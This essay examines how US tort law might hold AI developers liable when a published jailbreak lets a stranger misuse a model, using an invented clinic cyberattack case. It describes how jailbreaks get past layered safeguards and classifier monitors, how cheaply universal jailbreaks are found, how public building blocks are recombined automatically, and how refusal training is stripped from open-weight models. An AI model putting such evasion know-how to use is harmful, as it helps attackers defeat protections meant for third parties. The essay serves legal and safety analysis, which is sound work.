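# Published jailbreaks and the legal standard of foreseeable misuse

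## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the two kinds of legal claim

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Developers train large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests such as those for working malware, and they put further checks around the models. Security researchers, hobbyists and criminals look for ways past these measures, and many of them publish what they find in papers, in code repositories or on social media. Anyone who reads about a jailbreak can then try it until the developer blocks it.

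If someone uses a published jailbreak to hurt a third person, the attacker is liable but may be abroad, anonymous or broke, so the victim's lawyers will look at the company that built the model. In the United States, tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, gives them two main kinds of claim. A negligence claim alleges that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a product liability claim alleges that what it supplied was defective. Both depend a good deal on whether the company should have expected the misuse, and a public post explaining how to do it is unusually concrete evidence on that point.

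Courts have had little chance to settle these questions. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan) describes a first batch of suits that have reached the courts since then, but the early examples, such as *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in Florida, concern harm to a chatbot's own user. For now, a stranger hurt through someone else's jailbreak would have to rely on general principles.

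### What a jailbreak has to get past

A safeguard is any measure against misuse. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists five practices: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model afterwards to behave safely, monitoring how people use it, controlling who gets access, and evaluating the model before release.

The system card for the GPT-5.6 models, the safety document OpenAI published alongside them, describes how such layers fit together. OpenAI trains the models to refuse dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, which are smaller, separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they identify as dangerous. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biological, chemical or hacking risks. If it does, a slower one determines which category of risk the answer falls into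 and can block it. In two of the three models, another set of classifiers monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through while a further check runs. Accounts that repeatedly trigger these safeguards get closer review and may lose access. Vetted security professionals can apply for looser limits.

No single layer catches everything. On test examples that OpenAI built to be difficult, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. Developers use several layers because another layer may still catch a request that gets past the first. The number of layers a jailbreak must get past also depends on what the attacker wants. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarizes two years of testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, notes that models answered some malicious requests directly, without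 a jailbreak.

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow one unblocks a single behaviour. Organisations use different tests for whether a jailbreak is universal. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first asked outside testers to obtain prohibited output on multiple examples, then ran the candidate jailbreaks through longer hacking benchmarks.

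OpenAI worried less about narrow jailbreaks in that release, reasoning that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that an attacker who needs a fresh jailbreak for each one soon finds the effort prohibitive. That is plausible for a long campaign against a bank, but less reassuring for a small target with weak defences, where one or two good answers might be enough. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, regard more limited jailbreaks as dangerous too when they reach high-risk fields. By September, OpenAI had moved some way towards that view. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it still put reusable jailbreaks first, but it also tracked task-specific failures that open up an important step towards severe harm.

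### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can change the product for all users at once, overnight if necessary, without users installing anything. It can adjust a classifier, retrain the model, suspend accounts or take the whole service offline. Safeguards outside the model can greatly reduce what a jailbreak achieves. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI found a universal jailbreak that let the model solve 83.0% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark with blocking turned off. With blocking on, the model solved 10.0%, and after further mitigations it solved none. The developer can still make these kinds of changes after launch.

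Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and alter them, and the developer cannot recall those copies. It can publish a better version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques cheaply remove the training to refuse, and that whoever runs the model can disable monitoring systems. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, put open-weight models at 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Filtering the training data is the one safeguard that might still work after a download, since a model cannot easily repeat what it never learned. The institute reports early evidence that this works, but it is unclear how precisely filtering can remove the harmful knowledge and spare the rest.

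The type of release changes which of the developer's decisions a court should examine. The developer of a hosted model keeps making relevant decisions for as long as a jailbreak works, while most of what the developer of an open-weight model could have done differently had to be done before release. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer who has patched a hosted model can therefore point out that the attacker could have used an open-weight model instead.

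### How often people publish jailbreaks

The best available count of jailbreaks specifically suggests that about two new ones appear a month on average, rather than one a week. The count comes from *SoK* (2026), a review of the technical literature from 2022 to August 2026. *SoK* found 271 candidate attack studies or methods. After removing duplicates and irrelevant work, it counted 116 distinct jailbreak attacks.

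*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) draws on a database of 932 preprints from the start of 2023 to the first half of 2026, or roughly five a week. But the database also covers other attacks on language models, as well as testing and safety training, and its owner does not publish the criteria for including a paper. So "weekly" understates how often research on attacking and defending language models appears in general, but no one has shown that new jailbreak methods appear that often.

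Both counts leave out most of what happens outside the research literature. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers publish on X, and that secrecy terms cover what researchers submit to the bounty programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic, so estimating a rate for the posts or the submissions would need a different kind of source. The evidence on posts is mostly anecdotal. A big release draws attempts at once, as the headline of Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) illustrates. Davies explains that such posts can quickly follow a system card that made a model look robust because developers defend some categories of request much harder than others. A post showing the model being offensive may not show whether it will help build a weapon.

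Once software can produce jailbreaks in bulk, the number of published ones also matters less than whether any of them works on a particular model on a particular day. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, had software recombine them, and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models it tested. Some of the blocks came from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about fifteen minutes. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

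### What testers find

The UK AI Security Institute has the longest public record on that question. In its December 2025 report, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models gave prohibited answers about as accurately as comparable models with no safeguards.

The report also compares two models released six months apart, both tested for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Defences had clearly improved, but the comparison also shows that a public jailbreak saves an attacker most of the work where it is still effective.

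The improvement was uneven. Biology is among the best-defended areas, and Davies reports that breaking biological safeguards took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute found hardly any relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). Resistance seemed to depend instead on how much effort the developer had put into defences. A plaintiff could use that finding to argue that weak safeguards were the developer's choice.

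Testing in 2026 found the same pattern in hacking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers had help that ordinary attackers don't get, including access to the monitor's reasoning and live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

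Attackers without that inside view seem to do worse, at least against the better-defended models. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models in July 2026 and estimated what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for each:

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; more than $14,000 |
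| Claude Fable 5 | none found; more than $14,000 |

These prices assume an attacker of little skill using FAR.AI's own toolkit, and an expert would probably do better.

The GPT-6 Astra results from September 2026 are more encouraging for developers. Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which require that a jailbreak unlock prohibited behaviour and that the model stay capable while jailbroken. OpenAI, searching with privileged access, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and then added mitigations. It still calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models" and thinks some universal ones probably exist for any model of this type.

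### Negligence

Negligence has five elements, and the injured person has to prove each of them on the balance of probabilities.

**Duty** is the question of whether the defendant owed the plaintiff any care. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property, which a company owes to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty does not depend on a contract, so a company can owe it to someone who has never heard of its model. But courts sometimes limit the duty for policy reasons, as some have done for gun manufacturers.

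A defendant is in **breach** if its conduct fell short of reasonable care. Courts give industry standards heavy weight, so a company that skips a precaution all its competitors take will have trouble explaining why.

A **but-for cause** is something without which the harm would not have happened. If the attacker would have done the same damage on the same day with a different tool, the developer's carelessness was not a but-for cause.

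**Scope of liability**, which many courts still call proximate cause, requires that the harm be of the kind that made the conduct careless. Say a clinic under cyberattack sends a patient to another hospital and a falling tree hits the ambulance. Without the attack the ambulance would not have been on that road, but falling trees are not why developers should guard against hacking. Courts also use this element to decide whether a criminal's deliberate act relieves the defendant of responsibility.

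**Injury** means actual harm of a kind the law compensates. A developer that ignores a dangerous jailbreak for a year is not liable for negligence if nobody is harmed.

### Product liability

Product liability focuses on what a company supplied rather than on how the company behaved, although the two overlap a good deal in practice. Most states let both buyers and injured bystanders sue. The usual starting point is the Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of US common law, which influences courts but is not law. Section 2 of its 1998 volume on product liability describes three kinds of defect.

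A product has a *manufacturing defect* when it departs from its maker's design, as when one bottle in a batch has a flaw in the glass. The maker is liable for the defect even if it took every possible care. The category fits software poorly because users normally get identical copies, so a jailbreak that works on one works on all.

A *design defect*, which affects every unit, is the most natural fit of the three for a jailbroken model. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost. Some states use a different or additional test, which is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. For a jailbroken model, the alternative design might be an extra classifier that a competitor already runs.

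A product has a *warning defect* if its maker failed to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. Warnings help people who want to avoid an accident but do little to stop a user who intends harm. The victim of a cyberattack has usually never seen the product's documentation.

All this assumes that an AI model is a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought that courts most often did not treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical object. That position is less certain now, because the *Garcia* court let product claims against a chatbot company go forward in 2025.

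### Physical injury and purely financial loss

A person with a physical injury can recover medical bills, lost wages and compensation for the injury itself. Someone who has lost only money has a much weaker claim. The Restatement's volume on economic harm starts from the rule that people have no general duty to avoid causing economic loss by accident, and product liability has a similar limit. Lawyers call this the economic-loss rule, and the extent of its exceptions varies by state.

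The main reason is that financial losses spread without any obvious stopping point. After a gas storage well near Los Angeles leaked for months from late 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost their customers. The businesses sued the gas company for lost income, and in 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claim, partly because it saw no workable way to decide which businesses were close enough to deserve payment. Similarly, a cyberattack that disables one network can cause losses for suppliers, customers and employees, and for their suppliers in turn, but it usually physically injures few people, and their number is easier to establish. Courts also expect businesses to deal with financial risk through contracts and insurance.

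Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty so that people could recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The proposal does not describe current law.

### The clinic case

An invented case puts these rules to work. The model is hosted, and it has safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Somebody posts a jailbreak publicly |
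| 2 | Somebody reports it to the developer |
| 6 | A stranger uses it to attack a clinic's network, and a patient is injured |
| 12 | The developer deploys a fix |

Patch latency is the time a developer takes to deploy a fix. Here it is twelve days from publication, or ten from the report. Only the days before the attack count for the patient's claim, so the developer had six days from publication, or four from the report, to deploy a fix.

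The patient never used the model and has no contract with its developer, but has a physical injury, which is the strongest kind of harm to sue over. The clinic has a weaker claim if it lost only income while its network was down. It could claim more easily for broken equipment, and corrupted records fall somewhere in between. Van der Merwe and colleagues give an example in which a developer releases a model without reasonably effective safeguards and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm. They think liability there is plausible. The clinic case is harder because this developer did have safeguards and someone bypassed them.

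It raises at least these questions:

- Did the developer have to foresee this particular jailbreak, or is it enough that somebody was bound to find one and use it for a break-in?
- Is a model defective in design when it does harm only after a user has defeated its safeguards?
- When did the developer know? The report arrived on day 2, but the post had been public since day 0, and earlier testing may have exposed the same weakness.
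- How fast should the fix have come, and should the developer have taken some cruder step, such as restricting the feature, while it worked on a proper one?
- Would a fix on day 5 have saved the patient? The answer depends on the jailbreak's capability gain, meaning how far it took the attacker beyond what other available tools already allowed.
- Would the patient do better under European law, which has its own rules on defective software?
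- If the developer is liable, how much does it owe, and what share falls on the attacker, or on a clinic that neglected its own security?

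## What exactly has to be foreseeable

If the clinic's patient sues, the developer will probably argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular jailbreak, and the patient's lawyers will reply that everyone in the industry expected some jailbreak. Both can be true, so much depends on how specific a prediction the court requires. Courts applying American negligence law also consider foreseeability three times in the same lawsuit, and the level of detail changes from one stage to the next.

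| Element | Who usually decides | What has to be foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The judge | Depends on the state: anything from nothing at all to harm to this particular plaintiff |
| Breach | The jury | The range of harms that the conduct risked, and how likely and severe they were |
| Scope of liability | The jury | An injury of the same general kind as the one that happened |

### Duty

Duty comes first and is a question of law, so a judge who finds the harm unforeseeable at this stage can end the case before it reaches a jury.

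The classic example is *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928). Guards helping a man onto a moving train knocked a package wrapped in newspaper out of his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and the shock knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, which hit Helen Palsgraf. Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, held that the railroad had committed no wrong against her, because the guards could not tell from the package that it endangered someone standing so far away. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes the whole world a duty not to create unreasonable danger, and that any limit on liability for freak consequences is a matter of proximate cause.

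Comparing the patient to Mrs Palsgraf, a stranger far from the action, helps a developer less than it may seem to. The guards in her case had no way of knowing what was in the package, whereas a developer that tests its model for hacking ability and builds classifiers to contain that ability knows fairly well what the model can do.

The American Law Institute later took a position closer to Andrews's. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) sets out the relevant parts of the third Restatement's volume on physical harm, from its 2005 draft. Under Section 7, people by default owe reasonable care when their conduct may physically injure others. A judge may remove that duty for a whole class of cases by stating a reason of principle or policy, but under a comment to the section, unforeseeability does not count as such a reason. The drafters thought that judges were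 using "no duty" rulings to decide questions that belonged to juries. They relied on *Purging Foreseeability* (Cardi, 2005), which argued that foreseeability is so indeterminate that judges treat like cases differently.

The same volume also says that even highly foreseeable harm does not create a duty where someone has merely failed to help. A developer could try to describe a slow fix as a failure to rescue the clinic from a criminal. That argument looks hard to make about a hosted model, because the developer's own servers produced the answers the attacker used.

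Arizona adopted the Restatement's approach in *Gipson v. Kasey* (2007), where its supreme court expressly told courts not to consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. Sources disagree about Wisconsin. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, lists it beside Arizona, citing a 2009 decision, *Behrendt v. Gulf Underwriters*. Zipursky cites a 2008 case and puts it among the 47 states that gave foreseeability a significant role in duty. The 2009 decision may have changed Wisconsin's position. Kentucky adopted the Restatement's approach in 2013 and New Mexico did in 2014. Kentucky's courts did so because they wanted fewer judges throwing out claims before trial.

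Most states have not followed. *The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf* (Cardi, 2011) reviewed case law from every US jurisdiction and found foreseeability "nearly ubiquitous" in duty decisions, often as the most important factor. But the courts disagreed about what had to be foreseeable. By Abungu's summary of the survey, they split almost evenly between the harm, the harm to this plaintiff, the risk, and foreseeability in general with no stated object. Most courts looked closely at the plaintiff's particular injury. Others asked whether the injury belonged to a class of risk that the defendant had created, but in practice they often ended up examining the details anyway. Only a handful consistently asked whether the conduct created some general range of harm and left the plaintiff's own injury for later. Abungu thinks little has changed since 2011.

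Individual states can be hard to summarize. According to Steenson's *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (2023), Oregon leaves foreseeability to the jury in all but the most extreme cases. Minnesota requires the specific facts to be foreseeable, but its courts have also indicated that close cases should go to the jury. New York, which decided *Palsgraf*, now holds that foreseeability determines how far a duty extends, not whether one exists, although Abungu still counts its courts among those that examine duty case by case. On identical facts, the clinic's patient could get to a jury in Phoenix and lose before a judge somewhere else.

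### Breach and scope of liability

At the breach stage, the jury asks what could have resulted from the conduct. Under Section 3 of the Restatement volume, it considers the foreseeable likelihood of harm, the foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions. Abungu borrows an illustration from Cardi's earlier article. Two friends drink the same amount and drive home; one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent, because each exposed other people to the same dangers. So the jury in the clinic case would consider everything a person might do with a jailbroken model of this ability, not just what this attacker did.

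The actual injury matters again when deciding the scope of liability. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In the Restatement's example, a father hands a child a loaded gun and the child drops it on somebody's foot. It is foreseeable that a child might drop a gun, but the father was careless because the child might fire it, so the foot injury falls outside the scope of liability. The drafters preferred this test to plain foreseeability, which leaves unclear who must foresee what, and when.

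All of this leaves room for a good deal of storytelling. Critics have complained for a century that a court can describe almost any consequence as foreseeable or unforeseeable depending on how it tells the story, as Witt and Savige (2023), in *Foreseeability Conventions*, observe. Here are three accurate descriptions of what happened to the clinic:

- A criminal misused a powerful AI model and somebody got hurt.
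- A criminal got past a model's cyber safeguards and attacked a healthcare provider.
- A stranger took a technique that someone had posted on Monday and used it to break into this particular clinic on Sunday.

The patient's lawyers will use the first description, which nearly anyone could have predicted, or the second. The developer's lawyers will use the third, which nobody could have predicted.

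### The argument that new jailbreaks are foreseeable

The patient's best argument has two premises:

1. Somebody will find a jailbreak for any model of this kind.
2. Courts ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact route by which it came about.

If both hold, harm through a jailbreak is foreseeable even when the technique is new.

Developers have supplied much of the evidence for the first premise themselves. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, and the company expects people to find some in its own models. Earlier the same month, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks and that universal ones would probably be found eventually. OpenAI has also described jailbreaks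 as endemic. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it had tested.

Anthropic made these statements just after the US government, having learned of one jailbreak, forced it to withdraw a model. The company argued that a narrow flaw should not be grounds for a recall when no developer can prevent every such flaw. The argument is reasonable, but after a later attack it would be very awkward for Anthropic to tell a jury that a jailbreak had been too remote a possibility to consider.

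A developer probably wouldn't be much better off saying nothing. The Restatement's test is what a reasonable person would have foreseen, whether or not the defendant did. Under its comments, reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how large a risk is, so a company that had never looked for jailbreaks in its model could also be faulted for not looking.

Still, the premise as worded shows only that somebody will almost certainly find *a* jailbreak, which is less than the patient needs to prove. Anthropic expected many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and reported on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The technique that led to the government's order had gotten the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same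 flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. A jailbreak like that hardly makes an injury to a patient foreseeable.

The first premise should therefore say that somebody will sooner or later find a jailbreak that gives real help with a harmful task, and that somebody will use it to do harm. For a weakly defended model, one that FAR.AI's software could break for the price of a dinner, this prediction is about as safe as the original. For the best-defended models, it is very likely to come true. The law has only ever required that a reasonable developer would have anticipated the danger, not that the harm was certain, and the reworded premise seems to meet that standard for any model with serious hacking ability.

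### The type of harm and the route it takes

Good authority supports the second premise. Even in *Palsgraf*, which the defendant won, Cardozo endorsed a version of it, writing that someone who launches a force known to be destructive does not escape liability just because it takes an unexpected path. In *Tetro v. Town of Stratford* (1983), a Connecticut court asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi 2024) applies the idea to AI and calls the precise manner of injury unimportant if the developer should have foreseen the general nature of the harm.

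English law reached a similar rule less directly. In 1850 the judge Baron Pollock, whom Owen (2009) quotes, thought that no defendant should be liable for consequences that no reasonable person would expect. The Court of Appeal held otherwise in *In re Polemis* (1921). Workers had dropped a plank into a ship's hold, starting a fire that destroyed the ship. The charterers had to pay for the loss, although nobody could reasonably have expected a falling plank to start a fire. Andrews cited the case with approval in *Palsgraf*.

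The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the Commonwealth, rejected *Polemis* in *The Wagon Mound* in 1961. Oil spilled from a ship in Sydney Harbour had caught fire and burned a wharf. It was foreseeable that the oil would foul the wharf, but the ship's operator was not liable for the fire, a different type of damage, because a reasonable person would not have known that this oil could burn on water.

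The other half of the rule comes from *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish appeal that the House of Lords decided in 1963. Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy went exploring, a lamp fell in, and an explosion burned him badly. The boy won because it was foreseeable that a lamp could burn a child, even though the explosion was not. A new jailbreak looks a lot like the explosion in *Hughes*, because it is an unexpected way of causing an injury that the safeguards existed to prevent.

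These cases do not bind American courts, and the rule leaves some questions open in both countries. One is how broadly to define a type. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council had left a rotting boat on its land, and two boys jacked it up to repair it. It fell on one of them. The Court of Appeal thought this was a different kind of accident from the foreseeable one, a child falling through rotten planks. The House of Lords applied the same rule but disagreed, because it defined the risk more broadly, as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt.

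A claim can also fail if the harm came about in a strange enough way. Abungu lists an "unexpected chain of events" among the reasons a plaintiff can lose at the proximate cause stage. The example given, *Bunting v. Hogsett*, favoured the plaintiff. A collision sent a railway engine around a circular track and into a second crash, and the court still held the passenger's injury foreseeable. That suggests courts accept fairly bizarre chains of events, though the risk remains. In the states that require the specific harm to be foreseeable, the premise may also fail at the duty stage.

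The hardest question for the clinic's patient may be whether bodily injury is the right type of harm. A developer could say that it foresaw only stolen data and lost money from hacking. *Palsgraf* left open whether someone whose carelessness threatened only property should also be liable for an unforeseeable injury to a person. The developer's own documents could defeat its argument. Anthropic's published list of the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block includes ransomware, sabotage of data and processes, and tampering with medical devices. A developer that kept a list like that would have trouble arguing that it had never thought of injured patients. It would be less clear whether an injury that somehow resulted from a hacked payroll system was foreseeable.

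### How broadly scholars would define the risk

Writers on AI liability mostly favour a broad definition of what must be foreseeable, but would apply it at different stages. Gabriel Weil, whose position Abungu describes, would have judges hold developers liable at the proximate cause stage if the general risk was reasonably foreseeable, even when the specific harm was not. Maarten Herbosch similarly asks whether a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, and thinks negligence law needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul. Choi expects duty to go unchallenged in most negligence cases, except perhaps those involving distant victims whom the developer could not have foreseen at release. Some courts might find that the developer owed those victims no duty, while others would consider the issue under proximate cause.

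Choi also notes that courts have sometimes found it reasonably foreseeable that attackers would hijack a system. The developer has a stronger defense when someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently from the original. This distinction will matter for open-weight models, because an attacker can change the weights directly instead of using a jailbreak.

Van der Merwe and colleagues are the least confident of the group. They think public warnings about misuse from experts and the companies themselves will support a finding that it was foreseeable. But they also call foreseeability "nebulous and pliable", and point out that courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair or undesirable. If they are right, a judge who fears ruinous liability for AI companies may describe the risk narrowly without mentioning that fear.

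Abungu would limit that discretion. The article covers only personal injuries involving autonomous agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. In states that examine duty case by case, courts would treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable when deciding whether the developer owed a duty. In states that presume a duty but allow policy exceptions, a developer could avoid that duty only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security. The rules on breach and proximate cause would not change, so the developer could still win before a jury.

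Abungu justifies the proposal by arguing that developers chose complex architectures that perform well but are hard to interpret and predict, and that they should not benefit from this opacity when somebody gets hurt. This justification is less convincing than the proposal itself. The more transparent alternatives the article mentions, such as decision trees and rule-based systems, cannot do what a large language model does, so developers were closer to choosing whether to build the product at all. A jailbreak case also does not depend much on opacity, since the person who caused the harm meant to cause it.

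A simpler argument for a broad category at the duty stage is that developers publicly describe misuse by jailbreak as a danger and spend heavily to prevent it. That argument would also cover an attacker who used the model as an ordinary chatbot, which Abungu's proposal does not cover. No court appears to have adopted any of these definitions in a case about a jailbreak.

### What the developer could say in reply

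A defence lawyer would object that the argument is too broad. If every developer knows that jailbreaks will happen, every harmful use of a model becomes foreseeable, and foreseeability no longer limits liability. A California court made the same complaint in a 1989 opinion that Witt and Savige quote: "there are clear judicial days on which a court can foresee forever."

The scope test still excludes freak accidents, such as the tree that falls on the ambulance, and the economic-loss rule bars many of the financial claims that might follow a large attack.

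For the central case, though, the objection is largely right. If an attacker uses a jailbreak to do what the safeguards were meant to stop, foreseeability won't protect the developer at the scope stage unless the court insists on a narrow description. That seems acceptable, because the foreseeability requirement spares people from paying for accidents they had no reason to guard against, and this developer was already guarding against this misuse. The patient must still prove carelessness and causation, and answer the separate argument that a criminal's deliberate act relieves the developer of responsibility.

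Hindsight bias is a more practical worry. Jurors who know that a patient was hurt will tend to think the attack was inevitable. Courts try to counter this by judging defendants on what they knew or should have known at the time. The general argument that jailbreaks were foreseeable is fairly safe from this bias because the evidence for it predates any injury. Anthropic says it warned about jailbreaks when it launched Fable 5. The bias is much more likely to affect claims that a particular technique was foreseeable. A jailbreak can look obvious once it is public and someone has explained why it works, and jurors may wonder why experts missed it. A developer's best protection would be test records from before the launch that show a serious search for jailbreaks.

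The objection that protects developers most is that a harm can be foreseeable without the risk being unreasonable. Zipursky explains that once a jury finds an injury reasonably foreseeable, it still has to ask whether ordinary care required the defendant to do anything about it. Carmakers know that people will die in their cars every year, but that knowledge alone does not make them negligent. Similarly, if perfect resistance to jailbreaks is impossible, a developer is not careless for failing to achieve it.

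No safeguard stops every jailbreak, so a patient who proves that the misuse was foreseeable must still prove that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions. But the lack of a perfect safeguard doesn't excuse a developer for omitting reasonable ones, and a jury can compare what this developer did with what it could have done.

The comparison also has to be fair to the developer. Zipursky imagines a plaintiff who argues that a cheap, specially engineered resin would have made a fireplace safer. He replies that it matters whether a reasonable architect could have known of the resin when the house was built. By the same reasoning, a safeguard invented later is not evidence that the developer was careless. Choi likewise would not expect a reasonable developer to adopt cutting-edge research before it is well established, although following industry standards is no defence if the whole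 industry lags behind.

### The clinic, with an old technique and a new one

Suppose first that the jailbreak posted on day 0 was a light reworking of a method that researchers had described a year earlier. The patient should then have little trouble showing foreseeability in any state. Even a judge who insists on a specific prediction would be satisfied, since a reasonable developer would have known about both the kind of attack and the kind of trick. The jury can move directly to why the model was still vulnerable. The developer may have a good answer, perhaps that blocking this variant would have stopped a lot of legitimate security work, but that answer is about whether it took reasonable care.

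If the technique relied on a weakness that nobody had described, its novelty should not matter to duty in Arizona, and under the Restatement's approach generally it would not be a reason to dismiss the case. In a state that examines duty closely, the developer has a real chance of ending the case early by persuading the judge to ask whether this particular technique and this particular clinic were foreseeable. If the case survives, the patient should still win on the scope question in most courts, as the burned boy did in *Hughes*, provided that a reasonable developer would have expected bodily injury to be among the harms from a cyberattack.

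The jailbreak's novelty helps the developer more on the question of breach. No one can train a model to resist a trick no one has thought of, so the patient would have to point to precautions that do not depend on knowing the technique. Account monitoring might have caught the attacker's behaviour, or another safeguard might have blocked the dangerous answer however the request was worded. The developer could also have prepared to respond quickly to new jailbreaks. If it had done all of this reasonably well, launching the model was probably not negligent, even though someone was bound to jailbreak it.

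But by the time the stranger used the technique on day 6, it had been public for six days and the developer had had a report on it for four. Novelty can excuse the state of the safeguards at launch, and perhaps for a short while after the post. It is a much weaker excuse for leaving a hosted model unchanged until the attack. The developer of an open-weight model could no longer change the copies in circulation, so for that developer novelty remains nearly as strong a defence as it was at launch.

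## Foreseeable misuse and defeated safeguards in American product liability

The clinic's patient could also sue in product liability, alleging that the model's design was defective because its safeguards were too easy to defeat. The patient would first have to show that the model counts as a product and that its developer had to allow for the attacker's trickery. A court would then compare the model with a safer version the developer could have supplied.

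### Whether a chatbot is a product

The main American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a federal judge in Florida issued in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters that run on a language model. The company argued that it supplied a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims.

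The judge distinguished the app from what its characters said. American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and they have rejected suits that blamed a killing on a video game's story. But some courts treat the medium that delivers the words as a product. The judge relied partly on a Florida trial court's decision in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver. That court held that Lyft's app was a product because the alleged defect was in the app itself.

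Some of Garcia's complaints were about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others were about design: the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent material and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. The judge held that Character.AI was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions in it.

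The judge made that ruling on a motion to dismiss, where the plaintiff's allegations are assumed to be true. No appeals court has reviewed it, and the judge refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Character.AI and its co-defendant Google then agreed in principle to settle this and similar cases, and that the filings contain no admission of liability.

No court appears to have decided since then whether a large language model is a product. The closest rulings are about social media, and they conflict. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts a California judge who found Facebook "more akin to a service" with a federal judge who examined each platform function separately. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent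 in designing addictive features in March 2026, but a negligence verdict does not require a finding that a platform is a product.

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product wherever it is sued. Its filings in California call ChatGPT a "software-based service". In Florida, victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University allege that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company replied in October 2026 that ChatGPT is not a product and that OpenAI is not liable for someone else's crime. The Florida suits resemble the clinic case more than *Garcia* does, because the injured people were not the chatbot's users. A ruling in them could matter a great deal to the patient.

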